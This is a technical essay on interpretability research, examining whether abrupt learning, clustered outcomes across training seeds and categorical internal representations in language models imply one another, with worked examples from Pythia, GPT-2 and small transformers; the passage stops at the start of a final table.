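For the numbers 4 to 20, an autoencoder might learn latents that respond to 4–6, 7–9, 10–13 and 14–20. To see which of these divisions reflect the model's activations, we could train several more autoencoders with different seeds and sizes and record where their latents switch on and off. If the division at 10 stays in place while those at 7 and 14 move, the division at 10 reflects something in the activations, and the other two are probably accidents of how the autoencoder split the range.

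## Inferences from one sense of discreteness to another

A sudden rise in a score, a split between training runs and a yes-or-no code inside a network are signs of one another only given an extra premise, which is easy to overlook and which researchers have rarely tested. The inference from abrupt timing to categorical outcomes comes closest to being valid.

### From sudden arrival to two groups of runs

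If a skill rises quickly in every run, few runs will be partway through the rise at any given step, including the last. This seems to imply that the final scores will form two groups, one from runs that have the skill and one from runs that don't.

This conclusion holds only if runs learn the skill at widely different steps and training stops before all of them have learned it. If every run learned it between steps 1,000 and 3,000, they would all have it at step 143,000 and form one group. Recalling a list of nouns word for word may be such a skill in the Pythia models, since it appeared early in training at every size that Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak tested.

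If arrival times do vary widely, a fixed stopping point is enough to split runs into two groups. Suppose each rise takes 2,000 steps and its midpoint follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the step follows a bell curve. If the median is step 100,000 and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 0.5, about two thirds of runs learn the skill between steps 61,000 and 165,000.

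| Training stops at step | Skill not begun | Partway | Skill complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 91% | 1.2% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 49% | 1.6% | 49% |
| 143,000 | 23% | 0.9% | 76% |
| 200,000 | 8% | 0.3% | 92% |
| 400,000 | 0.3% | 0.01% | 99.7% |

At step 143,000, the scores form two groups with almost none in between. With 200 runs, Hartigan's dip test would easily reject the hypothesis that the distribution has a single peak. Yet every run follows the same course and would learn the skill if training continued.

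The share of runs caught partway is roughly

$$\Delta \cdot f(T)$$

where $\Delta$ is the length of the rise in steps and $f(T)$ is the density of arrival times at the stopping step $T$. For two groups to appear, the rise has to be short compared with the spread of arrival times across runs. Being short compared with the whole run, which is what abrupt timing means, isn't enough. If each rise took 100,000 steps instead of 2,000, about 46% of runs would be partway at step 143,000, and there would be no gap.

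Baherwani and colleagues found that copying arrived suddenly and at scattered steps in Pythia. The small models that couldn't copy at step 143,000 may therefore have been late, or may have settled on another way of predicting the next digit. Longer training could separate these explanations. Suppose 24% of runs had settled on another rule and the rest had learned to copy by step 143,000. The final scores would look the same as in the table, but at step 400,000 the share that could copy would still be 76%, rather than the 99.7% expected if the other runs were only late.

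A late success proves that a run hadn't settled, but a run that keeps failing may not have settled either. If the standard deviation of the log arrival time were 1.5, 18% of runs would still lack the skill at step 400,000, even though all of them would learn it eventually. The learning rate also has to stay high enough during the extra training for the weights to change.

Existing checkpoints allow a test that takes less compute. In the example, the share of runs with the skill rises from 50% at step 100,000 to 76% at step 143,000. If the failing runs had settled and the others had learned early, the share would stay flat between those steps. Even ten runs would provide some evidence, because under the late-arrival explanation the chance that none of them would learn the skill in those 43,000 steps is only about 5%. The wrong answers are also evidence, because a run that has settled on another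 rule should make the same kind of mistake every time, while a run that could still learn the skill may spread its probability over many digits.

In grokking experiments, stopping training too early can make a late jump in accuracy look like one that never happens. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, trained small transformers to add modulo 97 with different amounts of weight decay, using three seeds for each. Accuracy on new sums jumped after about 8,900 steps on average with a weight decay of 1.0, and after about 147,000 with 0.1. With no weight decay, no run had jumped by step 50,000, and Yang's table lists the result as "never". All the runs with a weight decay of 0.1 would also have counted as "never" if they had stopped at step 50,000.

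Zero weight decay may still be a special case. Yang found that the wait was roughly proportional to the weight decay raised to the power −1.23, which implies an infinite wait at zero. But that formula describes runs with nonzero weight decay, and 50,000 steps is too few to check whether it holds at zero.

### From sudden arrival to a categorical code

Sudden learning can also look like evidence that a network represents concepts categorically. On this reasoning, the network lacks a concept before its performance rises and has it afterwards, so it must store the concept as a yes or a no.

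The argument uses "yes or no" in two ways. The premise is about whether the network has the concept at a given training step, while the conclusion is about whether a given input falls under the concept. A network could suddenly learn to track temperature and still represent 20 °C, 21 °C and 22 °C as points along a line.

A network can learn abruptly without forming a categorical representation. The two-layer linear network learns its association suddenly, but the association's strength, $uv$, is a real number, and the trained network's output for an input of 0.5 is half its output for an input of 1. The modular-addition network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues analyzed is a less artificial example. Its accuracy on new sums jumped, but it represents numbers as angles on circles, and angles can vary continuously.

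To infer a categorical representation from an abrupt jump in training, we would need to know that whatever the network acquired at the jump takes only a few values across inputs. A researcher could give the checkpoints before and after the jump inputs that vary by degrees, then replace the later checkpoint's activations with category averages and check whether its answers stay the same.

Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, developed a method that could do much of this. At each layer and checkpoint, they break the activations into parts, put only some of the parts back into the model, and test whether it still behaves the same way. Across seven models, they needed substantially fewer parts to preserve behaviour than to reconstruct the activations. Much of the content of a network's activations may therefore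 make little difference to its output, so a test for categories should measure the effect on behaviour as well as the shape of the activations. Adding graded inputs to this method would supply the missing evidence.

### Verb classes in GPT-2

Research on grammar comes closer to connecting timing with categories. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, asked whether a language model first learns how individual verbs behave or how whole classes of verbs do. The question comes from a dispute about whether children form abstract classes early or store examples and generalise from them gradually.

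Jian and Manning studied 450 checkpoints, spanning 400,000 training steps, from a later project's from-scratch retraining of OpenAI's GPT-2 small. They compared verbs of giving ("sell") with verbs of motion ("walk"), both followed by "to the", and reciprocal verbs ("speak") with verbs like "spray", both followed by "with the". A model that has learned the first distinction should predict a recipient after "sold it to the" and a place after "walked to the".

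For each verb, they averaged the model's next-token probabilities over many real sentences. They then compared every two verbs with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D(A, B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x A(x)\log_2\frac{A(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x B(x)\log_2\frac{B(x)}{M(x)}$$

Here $A(x)$ and $B(x)$ are the average probabilities of token $x$ after the first and second verbs, and $M$ is the average of $A$ and $B$. The divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 bit if they have no token in common. If "public" has a probability of 90% and "airport" 10% after one verb, and 10% and 90% after the other, the divergence is 0.53 bits. If the probabilities after the second verb are 80% and 20% instead, it is 0.014 bits.

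A verb counted as showing class-level learning when its predictions were significantly closer to those of its own class than to those of the other class. The sign of word-level learning was growing divergence between verbs of the same class. Differences between verbs of giving and verbs of motion appeared 50 steps before differences within either class. For the second pair of classes, both appeared at the same time. So word-level learning did not come first in either comparison.

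The class differences also arose quickly. Verbs of giving and motion had clearly separated by step 300, and the divergence between the two classes peaked at step 3,000, less than 1% of the way through the run. Verbs within each class kept drifting apart until the end. A single model can therefore learn the difference between two classes abruptly and the differences between their members gradually.

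These results are good evidence that the model generalises across verbs. Jian and Manning also built a comparison learner that counted only which words occurred near each verb. In this learner, verbs of giving became less alike and then more alike as it processed more text, and it didn't consistently separate the verb classes. Learning from the same text therefore doesn't always produce the order found in GPT-2.

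But a network without verb categories could produce the same order. Suppose it assigns each verb one number, the final probability of a recipient rather than a place, with 0.9 for "give", 0.8 for "sell" and 0.1 for "go". At the start of training the network predicts 0.5 for all three, and the predictions then move towards their final values at the same relative pace. The divergence between "give" and "go" passes 0.001 bits when the predictions have covered about 5% of the distance, but the divergence between "give" and "sell" doesn't pass it until they have covered about 36%. An observer would see a difference between the classes before any difference within them, even though the network represented the verbs on a continuous scale throughout.

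The divergence exaggerates this lead because it grows roughly with the square of small differences in probability. The linear networks that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli analysed also learn broad distinctions before fine ones, though they have no discrete internal states.

Verbs that fit both classes would test whether the model represents the classes on a sliding scale. "Send" can take a recipient or a place, and other verbs take one more often than the other, to varying degrees. If the model's activations for such verbs fall close to one class or the other, with few in between, the model represents the classes as categories. If the activations spread out in proportion to how often each verb takes a recipient in the training text, the representation is graded. A small number of Jian and Manning's verbs weren't significantly closer to either class, and those might be a good place to start.

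Jian and Manning measured only predictions, and acknowledge that the changes in representations remain to be explained. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared features in language models at different stages of pretraining and found that some moved from detecting particular tokens to detecting groups of words, such as nouns formed from verbs. This shift continued after accuracy had levelled off. If a model's internal features can become more general after its predictions have, we cannot reliably infer the order of changes in its representations from its behaviour.

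The study of GPT-2 also shows that a sudden rise needn't correspond to one whole concept. In a second experiment, Jian and Manning tested whether the model had learned that a verb in a relative clause can lack its usual object, as in "the person that they spoke with". The median onset was step 950 for reciprocal verbs and step 1,900 for verbs of giving. The model learned what a linguist might call one rule separately for two sets of verbs.

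### What it means for a model to know a concept

Zhao and colleagues infer categorical representations from categorical outcomes in an argument about breakthroughs with scale. They write that the discontinuities are real because each model "firmly either *knows* or *does not know* a given concept". Their evidence is that runs with different seeds fall into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group.

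An argument from categorical outcomes to categorical representations would have two premises. The first is that final scores fall into two groups, and the second is that models in the high group have the concept and models in the low group lack it. The conclusion would be that each model contains the concept either fully or not at all. This conclusion depends mostly on the second premise, which equates a model's score with its internal state.

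The image generators that Park, Okawa and colleagues trained are a reason to doubt that premise. Some of them failed to combine "small" and "blue" when prompted in the ordinary way, even though they had the ability to do so.

Categorical outcomes do not imply categorical representations. Suppose 100 networks are trained to say whether a temperature is above freezing, using examples that are half above and half below. Sixty of them represent temperature on a continuous scale and compare it with 0 °C, so they score 100%. The other forty always answer "above" and score 50%. The scores form two separate groups, but none of the networks represents temperature as two categories.

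Zhao and colleagues recorded scores and losses, which support some readings of their sentence much better than others:

| Reading of "knows or does not know" | Support in their data | What would test it further |
|---|---|---|
| Few runs score between the two groups | Good at some model sizes, with doubts about the measure for long sums | Error rates per token on a logarithmic scale |
| Each run applies one rule to every item | Good for question-formation runs at 100%; weaker elsewhere | Item-by-item answers |
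| Each run will stay in its group | Weak | Longer training at a constant learning rate |
| The concept is present or absent inside the model | None | Patching between successful and failing runs |
| The model represents inputs as separate kinds | None | Activations for inputs that vary by degrees |

Even the first reading doesn't cover every trained model, since the three-layer question-formation models formed a single group around 70%. A low score on the multiple-choice questions reflected a failure to follow the answer format, so it didn't show ignorance of the subject.

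"Firmly" could also suggest that the difference is permanent. Zhao and colleagues trained their addition and counting models until they converged on the lengths seen in training, with a limit of 10,000 steps for the counting models. But models can converge on training data before their performance on new kinds of input settles, as the late switches to the hierarchical rule in question formation showed.

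The sentence is more defensible in context. Zhao and colleagues were answering the argument that sharp jumps come from the choice of measure. They argued that a jump can reflect a real difference between one model and the next. On that reading, "knows" is shorthand for belonging to the high-scoring group. It would be more exact to say that, at model sizes where scores have two peaks, most runs perform either very well or very badly, and a hard cut-off in the measure doesn't fully explain the gap. The data support that claim but are not evidence about representations.

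### From separate features to sudden formation

The last inference is from categorical representations to abrupt timing. If a trained network contains a list of separate features, and each feature is either on the list or not, then each should have been added at a definite moment, and learning should consist of sudden additions.

A categorical representation would have to be learned abruptly only if its features couldn't exist in a weak or partial form. In neural collapse, a network's representations of examples from the same class cluster more tightly as training goes on, so even a representation that ends up close to a finite set of values can develop gradually.

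Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, traced features through the training of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They used a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that reads activations from several checkpoints at once. It gives each feature one pattern of activity across texts, together with a separate direction at every checkpoint:

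$$\hat{a}^{\theta}(x) = W^{\theta} f(x) + b^{\theta}$$

Here $\hat{a}^{\theta}(x)$ is the reconstruction of the activations for input $x$ at checkpoint $\theta$, $f(x)$ lists how active each feature is, and each column of $W^{\theta}$ is one feature's direction at that checkpoint. The crosscoder's training penalises unnecessary activity, so a feature's column should be short at checkpoints where the feature contributes little. Ge and colleagues used the column's length to measure the feature's strength. As a check, they trained probes to detect the same features at each checkpoint. The probes' errors fell as the columns grew longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

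Some features were present in the random starting weights and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, then reached full strength at widely different times. Ge and colleagues found that some appeared abruptly and others grew gradually. Features that respond to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Those that respond to a repeated pattern, as in copying, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

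The late features are harder to time. Ge and colleagues used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including every one before step 10,000 but only eight between steps 47,000 and 143,000. Those eight are spaced about 13,700 steps apart, so a late feature that seems to appear all at once could have taken almost a tenth of the run to form. The penalty on weak activity may also push a faint early version of a feature towards zero, which would make its rise look steeper.

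The crosscoder can measure when a feature becomes strong, but it can't show a graded response turning into a yes-or-no one. By construction, a feature's response to a given text is the same at every checkpoint, apart from a cut-off for weak activity.

A skill can also depend on features that formed at different times. To choose "are" in "The teachers near the desk are", a model has to recognise the plural noun and ignore the phrase after it. Ge and colleagues found that features for plural nouns appeared before features for the intervening phrase, and that the feature contributing most changed during training. Even if each feature had formed suddenly, the skill might have improved in several stages or quite smoothly.

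Whether a feature has "formed" also depends on which of its properties we measure. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (*Features have life history. And we should care*, 2026) trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and matched features that were active on the same text. They identified about 50 long-lived features in each model. By step 1,000, 73% of these features were present in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one, and the set of texts each feature responded to had largely settled. But the features' directions started out almost unrelated to their final ones and kept changing for the rest of training.

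A feature's direction affects the model's predictions. When Stecher and colleagues replaced the directions of the long-lived features in the smaller finished model with those from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96 nats (natural-logarithm units), compared with 0.90 nats when they removed the features altogether. The features therefore formed early, judged by what they respond to, but their effect on the model's predictions was still far from finished at step 1,000.

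The early date partly results from how they chose the features. A feature had to be stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after the start, so it had to exist by step 40,000. They also had no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000. Their results therefore show that many lasting features begin early, but not whether those features begin suddenly.

Yang's "feature lottery" concerns the training of autoencoders, which are an interpretability tool, rather than the training of a language model. Yang trained the autoencoders on the activations of a frozen Pythia model and gave each latent a purity score, which was the share of the most common part of speech among the 100 tokens that activated the latent most.

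The lottery is the finding that latents with high purity early in training tend to have high purity at the end. The rank correlation with the final scores rose as follows:

| Step of autoencoder training | Share of training | Correlation with final purity |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.2% | 0.03 |
| 261 | 1.3% | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.41 |
| 2,154 | 11% | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.88 |

The correlation rose fastest early but was still far from complete after 5% of training. The tenth of latents with the highest purity at that point ended with an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the lowest tenth and 0.22 for randomly chosen tokens. An early advantage therefore tends to last, but the final features aren't all decided at once. Because purity is an average over tokens, it can't show whether an individual latent switches on abruptly or responds by degrees.

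Yang explains the onset with a theory of how clusters split. A second model tries to describe the activations as several round clusters of equal width, where $\beta$ is the inverse of each cluster's variance. As long as $\beta$ is small, the clusters all sit at the same point. They begin to separate when $\beta$ exceeds

$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the activations along the direction in which they vary most. Yang uses this crossing as a working definition of when a concept emerges.

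The crossing can occur whether or not the activations have natural divisions. If the activations along one direction form a single bell curve with a variance of 4, $\beta_c$ is 0.25. If they form two tight clusters at −2 and 2, the overall variance is the same, and so is $\beta_c$. The crossing shows that the activations are spread widely enough for several clusters to describe them better than one, which can also be true of continuous data.

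Even in the theory, the separation isn't sudden in size. The distance $\varepsilon$ that the clusters have moved apart follows, without noise,

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = (\beta - \beta_c)\,\varepsilon - \alpha\,\varepsilon^3$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. When $\beta - \beta_c$ and $\alpha$ are both 1, this is the equation with two end points at −1 and 1. In general the clusters settle at a distance of $\sqrt{(\beta - \beta_c)/\alpha}$, which grows continuously from zero as $\beta$ passes the threshold. With $\alpha = 1$, exceeding the threshold by 0.01 gives a distance of only 0.1.

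The crossing also does not mark when a network acquires a skill. In Yang's main modular-addition experiment, it came at about step 37, thousands of steps before accuracy on new sums jumped. It also occurred in the runs without weight decay, and none of those had learned the general method by the time they ended. Yang argues that the crossing makes a change possible and weight decay later causes it.

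Direct evidence for the original inference would require densely spaced checkpoints of a language model, an autoencoder trained on each, and inputs that vary gradually. Researchers could then measure separately how quickly a feature gains strength, how quickly its direction settles, and whether its response becomes more categorical.

### The cases side by side

Categorical outcomes don't imply abrupt timing, as the equation with two end points showed. Categorical representations don't imply categorical outcomes either. If every run on the same labelled images ends in full neural collapse, every run has the same arrangement of clusters, so there is only one outcome class.

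The table brings together the main cases. Only the linear network, which we can solve on paper, has an answer in all three columns.

| Case | Abrupt timing | Categorical outcomes | Categorical representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer linear network | Yes, from small starting weights | No; every small positive start reaches the same strength | No; it stores a real number |
| Digit copying in Pythia (Baherwani and colleagues) | Yes | Some small models fail; a gap between groups not tested | Not tested |
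| Addition of long numbers (Zhao and colleagues) | Not tested | Two groups at many sizes, with doubts about the measure | Not tested |
| Question formation (Qin and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues) | Width of the rise not tested | Two groups in some conditions; unstable or middling runs in others | Not tested |
| BERT models fine-tuned on sentence implication (Juneja and colleagues) | Not tested | Two groups by barriers between weights, with overlapping scores | Not tested |
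| Modular addition (Nanda and colleagues) | Yes for accuracy on new sums; gradual for the internal method | Not tested across many seeds | No; numbers lie on circles |
| Verb classes in GPT-2 small (Jian and Manning) | Yes between classes; gradual within them | Not tested; three runs learned in the same order | Not tested |
| Features in Pythia (Ge and colleagues) | Some abrupt, some gradual | Not tested | Not tested; the method assumes a list of features |
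| Last layer of image classifiers (Papyan and colleagues) | No; clusters tighten gradually | Not tested | Close to a finite code on training images; graded inputs not tested |
| Numbers from 4 to 20 in language models (Cacioli) | Not tested | Not tested | Mostly continuous, with a longer step from 9 to 10 |

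## What each sense supports in interpretability

The abstracts of Saphra's two 2025 talks give the same short argument for why discrete learning might make language models understandable. Written out as premises, it draws on different senses of discreteness at different steps:

1. Skills arrive in breakthroughs, and training runs fall into clusters. This needs abrupt timing and categorical outcomes.
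2. The breakthroughs and clusters mark discrete concepts that the models have learned. Taken literally, this needs categorical representation.
3. Researchers can identify the concepts from training dynamics and from random variation between runs. This uses timing and outcomes as sources of evidence.
4. The concepts predict how models behave. This needs runs in the same cluster to follow the same rule.
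5. People also think in discrete categories, so understanding the models may be within reach.

Saphra makes this argument tentatively, with an "if" and a "perhaps". Its weakest step is from breakthroughs and clusters to discrete concepts, because neither breakthroughs nor clusters imply a categorical representation.

### Defining a concept by what it predicts

The argument is stronger if a network can have a concept without representing it as a category. Saying that a model has the hierarchical rule for questions is then a short way to predict its answers to thousands of untested sentences. A network that represents temperature continuously and compares it with 0 °C would have the concept "above freezing", since saying so predicts all its answers.

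Discreteness still helps on this reading because it keeps the description short. If we know that a run always applies the hierarchical rule, we can predict its answer to every new sentence. Knowing that a run gets a random 60% of sentences right leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether it will get the next one right, almost as much as for a fair coin toss. For discreteness to help in this way, runs have to be consistent from item to item, which clusters of total scores don't guarantee.

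This reading supports a weaker conclusion, because it's possible to forecast a model's answers without knowing how it produces them. Two papers that Saphra co-wrote differ on whether forecasting is enough. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) adopt instrumentalism, the philosophical view that a theory's terms only have to be useful for prediction. In *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) treat prediction as necessary but not sufficient for understanding, and argue against settling for predictors that explain nothing.

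### Structures and skills that arrive together

If a structure inside a network is responsible for a skill, we might expect the two to arise together, as Saphra told Quanta Magazine. Abrupt timing makes this a useful test because we can identify when each appeared and compare the times. When a skill improves steadily throughout training, it will correlate with almost anything else that grows over the same period.

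The strength of the evidence depends on how the researcher found the structure. Suppose a run has 143 equal intervals between checkpoints, and a structure unrelated to the skill jumps in one of them at random. The jump will land in the same interval as the skill, or a neighbouring one, about 2% of the time. If the researcher searches 144 attention heads that each jump at a random time, about three will match by luck. Repeating the search in other runs adds little, because at least one head will match by luck in 95% of them. The evidence is much stronger if the researcher defines the structure in advance. If the skill arrives at a different time in each of five runs, an unrelated structure would match all five about four times in a billion.

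That calculation assumes that internal changes are spread evenly over training, but many happen early. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott describes an experiment on ambiguous words in Pythia models. For example, "lamb" means something similar in "marinated lamb" and "roasted lamb", but not in "friendly lamb". Around step 1,000, the models' activations began to reflect people's judgements about such pairs. In the smallest model, some heads began to attend to the clarifying word at the same time. Most of the features that Ge and colleagues traced in Pythia also began to form around then, so the shared timing alone would be weak evidence that the two changes are connected.

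Trott and a colleague then disabled the heads at every checkpoint. This hurt performance more than disabling random heads, but only after the skill had appeared, as we would expect if the model was using them. Performance didn't collapse, though, and it held up better in larger models, where several heads had overlapping functions. Further tests suggested that the heads in small models did something simple, such as attending to the previous word, so "disambiguation heads" would be a misleading name for them.

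Patching tests the link in the other direction by showing whether the structure is what an earlier checkpoint lacked. For copying in Pythia, attention was what the earlier checkpoint lacked.

A structure that helped a model learn a skill may later stop contributing to it. Biderman and colleagues cite research showing that language models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise the task in their weights. Timing is therefore evidence about how a skill began, and researchers have to test the finished model separately to see whether it still uses the structure.

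### Predicting a rule from attention patterns

Training many models lets researchers test whether those with a certain structure tend to behave in a certain way. Li and colleagues did this with 270 small transformers trained to accept or reject strings of parentheses. In the training data, every string to accept was properly nested, like (()), and every string to reject had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could succeed either by counting or by checking the nesting.

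Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses up to position $j$ in a string of length $n$. The counting rule accepts the string if $o(n) = c(n)$. The nesting rule also requires

$$o(j) \ge c(j) \quad \text{for every } j$$

The string `())(` satisfies the counting rule but not the nesting rule, because by the third position it has one opening and two closing parentheses. Li and colleagues call such a position a violation. Their out-of-distribution test had 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but incorrect nesting. A network that only compares the counts accepts them all and scores 0%, while one that checks nesting rejects them all and scores 100%.

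The networks had one, two or three layers and varied in number of heads and weight decay, with 15 runs for each combination of settings. Each got at least 99% of ordinary test strings right. Li and colleagues also studied 79 question-formation models that differed essentially only in their seeds.

They then looked for heads that reflected the hierarchical rule on ordinary inputs. In the parentheses networks, such a head gives every violation more attention than any other position, or gives every violation less attention than any other position, on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. In the question models, such a head puts more than a fifth of its attention, at the point just before the question begins, on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of examples. The table counts a model as hierarchical if it scored above 50% on the out-of-distribution test.

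| | Parentheses (180 models with two or three layers) | Questions (79 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the head that were hierarchical | 96% | 76% |
| Hierarchical models that had the head | 68% | 85% |

The association for questions is real, but it improves the forecast only slightly. Since 59 of the 79 models had the head, the percentages imply that about 53 were hierarchical. Guessing "hierarchical" every time would be right for 67% of the models, and predicting from the head's presence raises this to about 72%.

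In the parentheses task, the value of examining a model's internals depends on what else we know. Li and colleagues tested predictors on held-out models, measuring the probability that a predictor ranks a random nesting model above a random non-nesting one, which would be 0.5 by chance.

| Predictor | Held-out models with familiar settings | Held-out models with new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
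| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Familiar settings predicted the rule better than the heads did, but when the settings were new, only the internal measures helped. General statistics, such as the largest attention weight, did as well as the heads, and researchers can calculate them without any idea of nesting. Successful prediction therefore doesn't confirm the nesting interpretation of the heads.

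Li and colleagues also conclude that rule-following is categorical, but their counts only partly support this. Of the 180 deeper networks, 28 scored at least 90% and about 20 scored below 10%, so roughly 130 fell in between. The clusters also mix runs with different settings, so they aren't classes of outcome from a single training setup. The predictions don't depend on rule-following being categorical, since structure can also correlate with behaviour along a continuum.

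A third cluster, which the researchers did not expect, is better evidence that variation between runs can reveal a rule. Eighteen one-layer networks scored around 55%, close to chance, but gave nearly identical answers to individual strings because they accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. All 18 had been trained without weight decay. This rule would fail on ordinary strings, so the networks must have suppressed it there and used it only on unfamiliar ones.

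### When a predictive structure isn't a cause

To test whether the hierarchical heads caused the behaviour they predicted, Li and colleagues made every head in the parentheses networks attend equally to all earlier positions. This lowered the out-of-distribution score in networks with violation-detecting heads, which always attend more to violations. Although sign-matching heads predicted the nesting rule about equally well, the change raised the score in networks that had them. These heads attend to violations only if the last position is a violation, and otherwise attend to the rest of the string.

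A structure can therefore be a sign of a rule while working against it, just as a fever is a sign of infection but helps fight it. In the question models, disabling the predictive heads changed the average score by less than one point.

The reversal also depends on how the researchers classified the heads. It appeared when they used attention on the out-of-distribution strings. When they used attention on ordinary strings, as they had for the main predictions, disabling either type of head tended to lower the score. A quarter of the sign-matching heads behaved differently on the two kinds of string. The experiment shows that a head's causal role can differ from what its predictive value suggests, but it doesn't show that this is typical.

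It also shows why researchers should test mechanisms on unfamiliar inputs. Flattening attention reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and the effects on ordinary and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Someone who tested only ordinary strings could conclude that attention hardly mattered.

The claim that concepts predict behaviour has less support in ordinary language models. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* tested whether tools that read activations help AI agents predict how editing a prompt will change a model's behaviour. Agents with the tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The tools didn't use training history, so this isn't a test of Saphra's proposal, but it shows that tools can read activations without improving predictions of behaviour.

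### Naming what is inside one network

We need evidence about a model's representations to tell whether a list of named features describes the model faithfully. The timing of changes during training and correlations across runs can't show this. The features don't have to be yes-or-no, but their names have to be specific enough. For example, if the model's answers depend on the difference between 12 and 19, "ten or more" is an incomplete description.

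A convincing label can also come from the method or the data instead of the model. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which sparse autoencoders gave plausible interpretations of networks with random weights. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output, did the same, so running the method on an untrained network is an important control. They also cite work on BERT in which single neurons seemed to encode simple concepts partly because the researchers had examined too narrow a range of text. Testing the label on a different collection of text would expose this problem.

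### Class-selective neurons

Even a real structure with an accurate name may be unimportant to the finished network. Saphra's example is the class-selective neuron, which responds mainly to one class of image, such as cats. Researchers measure selectivity by comparing a neuron's average activation for its favourite class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average for all the others, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

$$S = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

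A neuron whose activation averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a penalty for selectivity to the training loss of three image networks.

| Network | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.6 times | +2 points |
| ResNet18 | 3 times | None detected |
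| ResNet20 | 2.5 times | None detected |
| ResNet20 | 20 times | About −2 points |
| VGG16 | 5 times | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 10 times | About −1 point |

Saphra told Quanta that performance improves when training prevents these neurons from developing. That is true of ResNet18 with a moderate penalty, but more generally, networks can lose much of their selectivity with little loss in performance. Leavitt and Morcos also found that the networks had mostly not moved the selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons.

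Saphra suggested such neurons may be vestigial, meaning they developed early in training and no longer matter. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) found evidence for this in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They trained a larger network, ResNet-50, for 90 passes through its data. In its early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass and fell over the next few. A strong penalty on selectivity from the start of training lowered accuracy throughout, but the same penalty made little difference if it began after the first pass.

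Selective neurons in those layers therefore seem to help early learning and then become largely unnecessary, although the strong penalty may also have disrupted early learning in other ways. In the last group of layers, however, selectivity stayed high, and removing selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones.

Someone who studied only the finished ResNet-50 could find the selective neurons and show that most were dispensable, but could not discover that the network had depended on them earlier in training. In the essay *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra uses the title phrase for methods that look only at a model's final state.

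### Other seeds and models with only one run

A mechanism found in one run may be absent from another run that behaves the same way. Nearly a third of the hierarchical parentheses networks had no head that met Li and colleagues' definition. These networks may have used a different method, since Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a transformer can check nesting with uniform attention.

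Biderman and colleagues recommend describing mechanisms at a level that stays the same across runs. They cite evidence that a broad mechanism can persist across checkpoints and model sizes while the neurons involved change. The heads most responsible for interpreting ambiguous words are also in different layers across seeds. The claim that one head finds the earlier match and another records the previous token may therefore hold for many runs, while a claim about neuron 347 in layer 8 may hold for only one.

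Developers rarely train a large model more than once, so researchers can seldom check claims about outcome classes in large models. If the only run learned a skill, researchers can rule out only success rates below 5% across runs, at the usual 95% confidence level. Trott reports that seeds of larger Pythia models make more similar predictions than seeds of smaller ones, which is somewhat reassuring. But similar predictions on ordinary text don't guarantee similar behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, as the fine-tuned BERT models showed.

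### The case for studying training

Biderman and colleagues argue that AI research relies too much on correcting finished models and should study how training produces their behaviour. They propose judging progress by three increasingly hard abilities: predicting a model's properties from its training setup, intervening when training goes wrong, and designing a procedure that reliably gives the desired result. Researchers can already predict a model's overall loss fairly well, but not most of its skills, biases or safety problems.

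Discrete learning would make it harder to forecast what a model will learn and to intervene during training. If a skill appears between two checkpoints, there is little time to intervene unless an internal measure changes beforehand. If outcomes are categorical and depend on the seed, the best forecast before training may be a probability, such as a 70% chance that a run will learn the hierarchical rule.

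Biderman and colleagues answer several objections, including that post-training fixes are more urgent while companies are deploying models. They accept that such fixes are often necessary but say the fixes don't prevent problems from arising.

The clearest published disagreement predates the paper. In *Position: A Critical Perspective on The Value in Studying Deep Learning Phenomena* (2025), Jeffares and van der Schaar argued that there is little evidence that many prominent phenomena, such as grokking, occur in real applications, and that explaining them one at a time may be an inefficient way to make progress. This is a reasonable objection to drawing broad conclusions from modular addition or strings of parentheses, but it is weaker against the research on copying, which used language models trained on ordinary text.

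In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) also favour studying training. They argue that a theory of the training process is already emerging, whereas Biderman and colleagues say the field is far from having one.

### Evidence for each kind of claim

A paper should say which of these claims it is making, because each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence a paper should show | Result that would count against it |
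|---|---|---|
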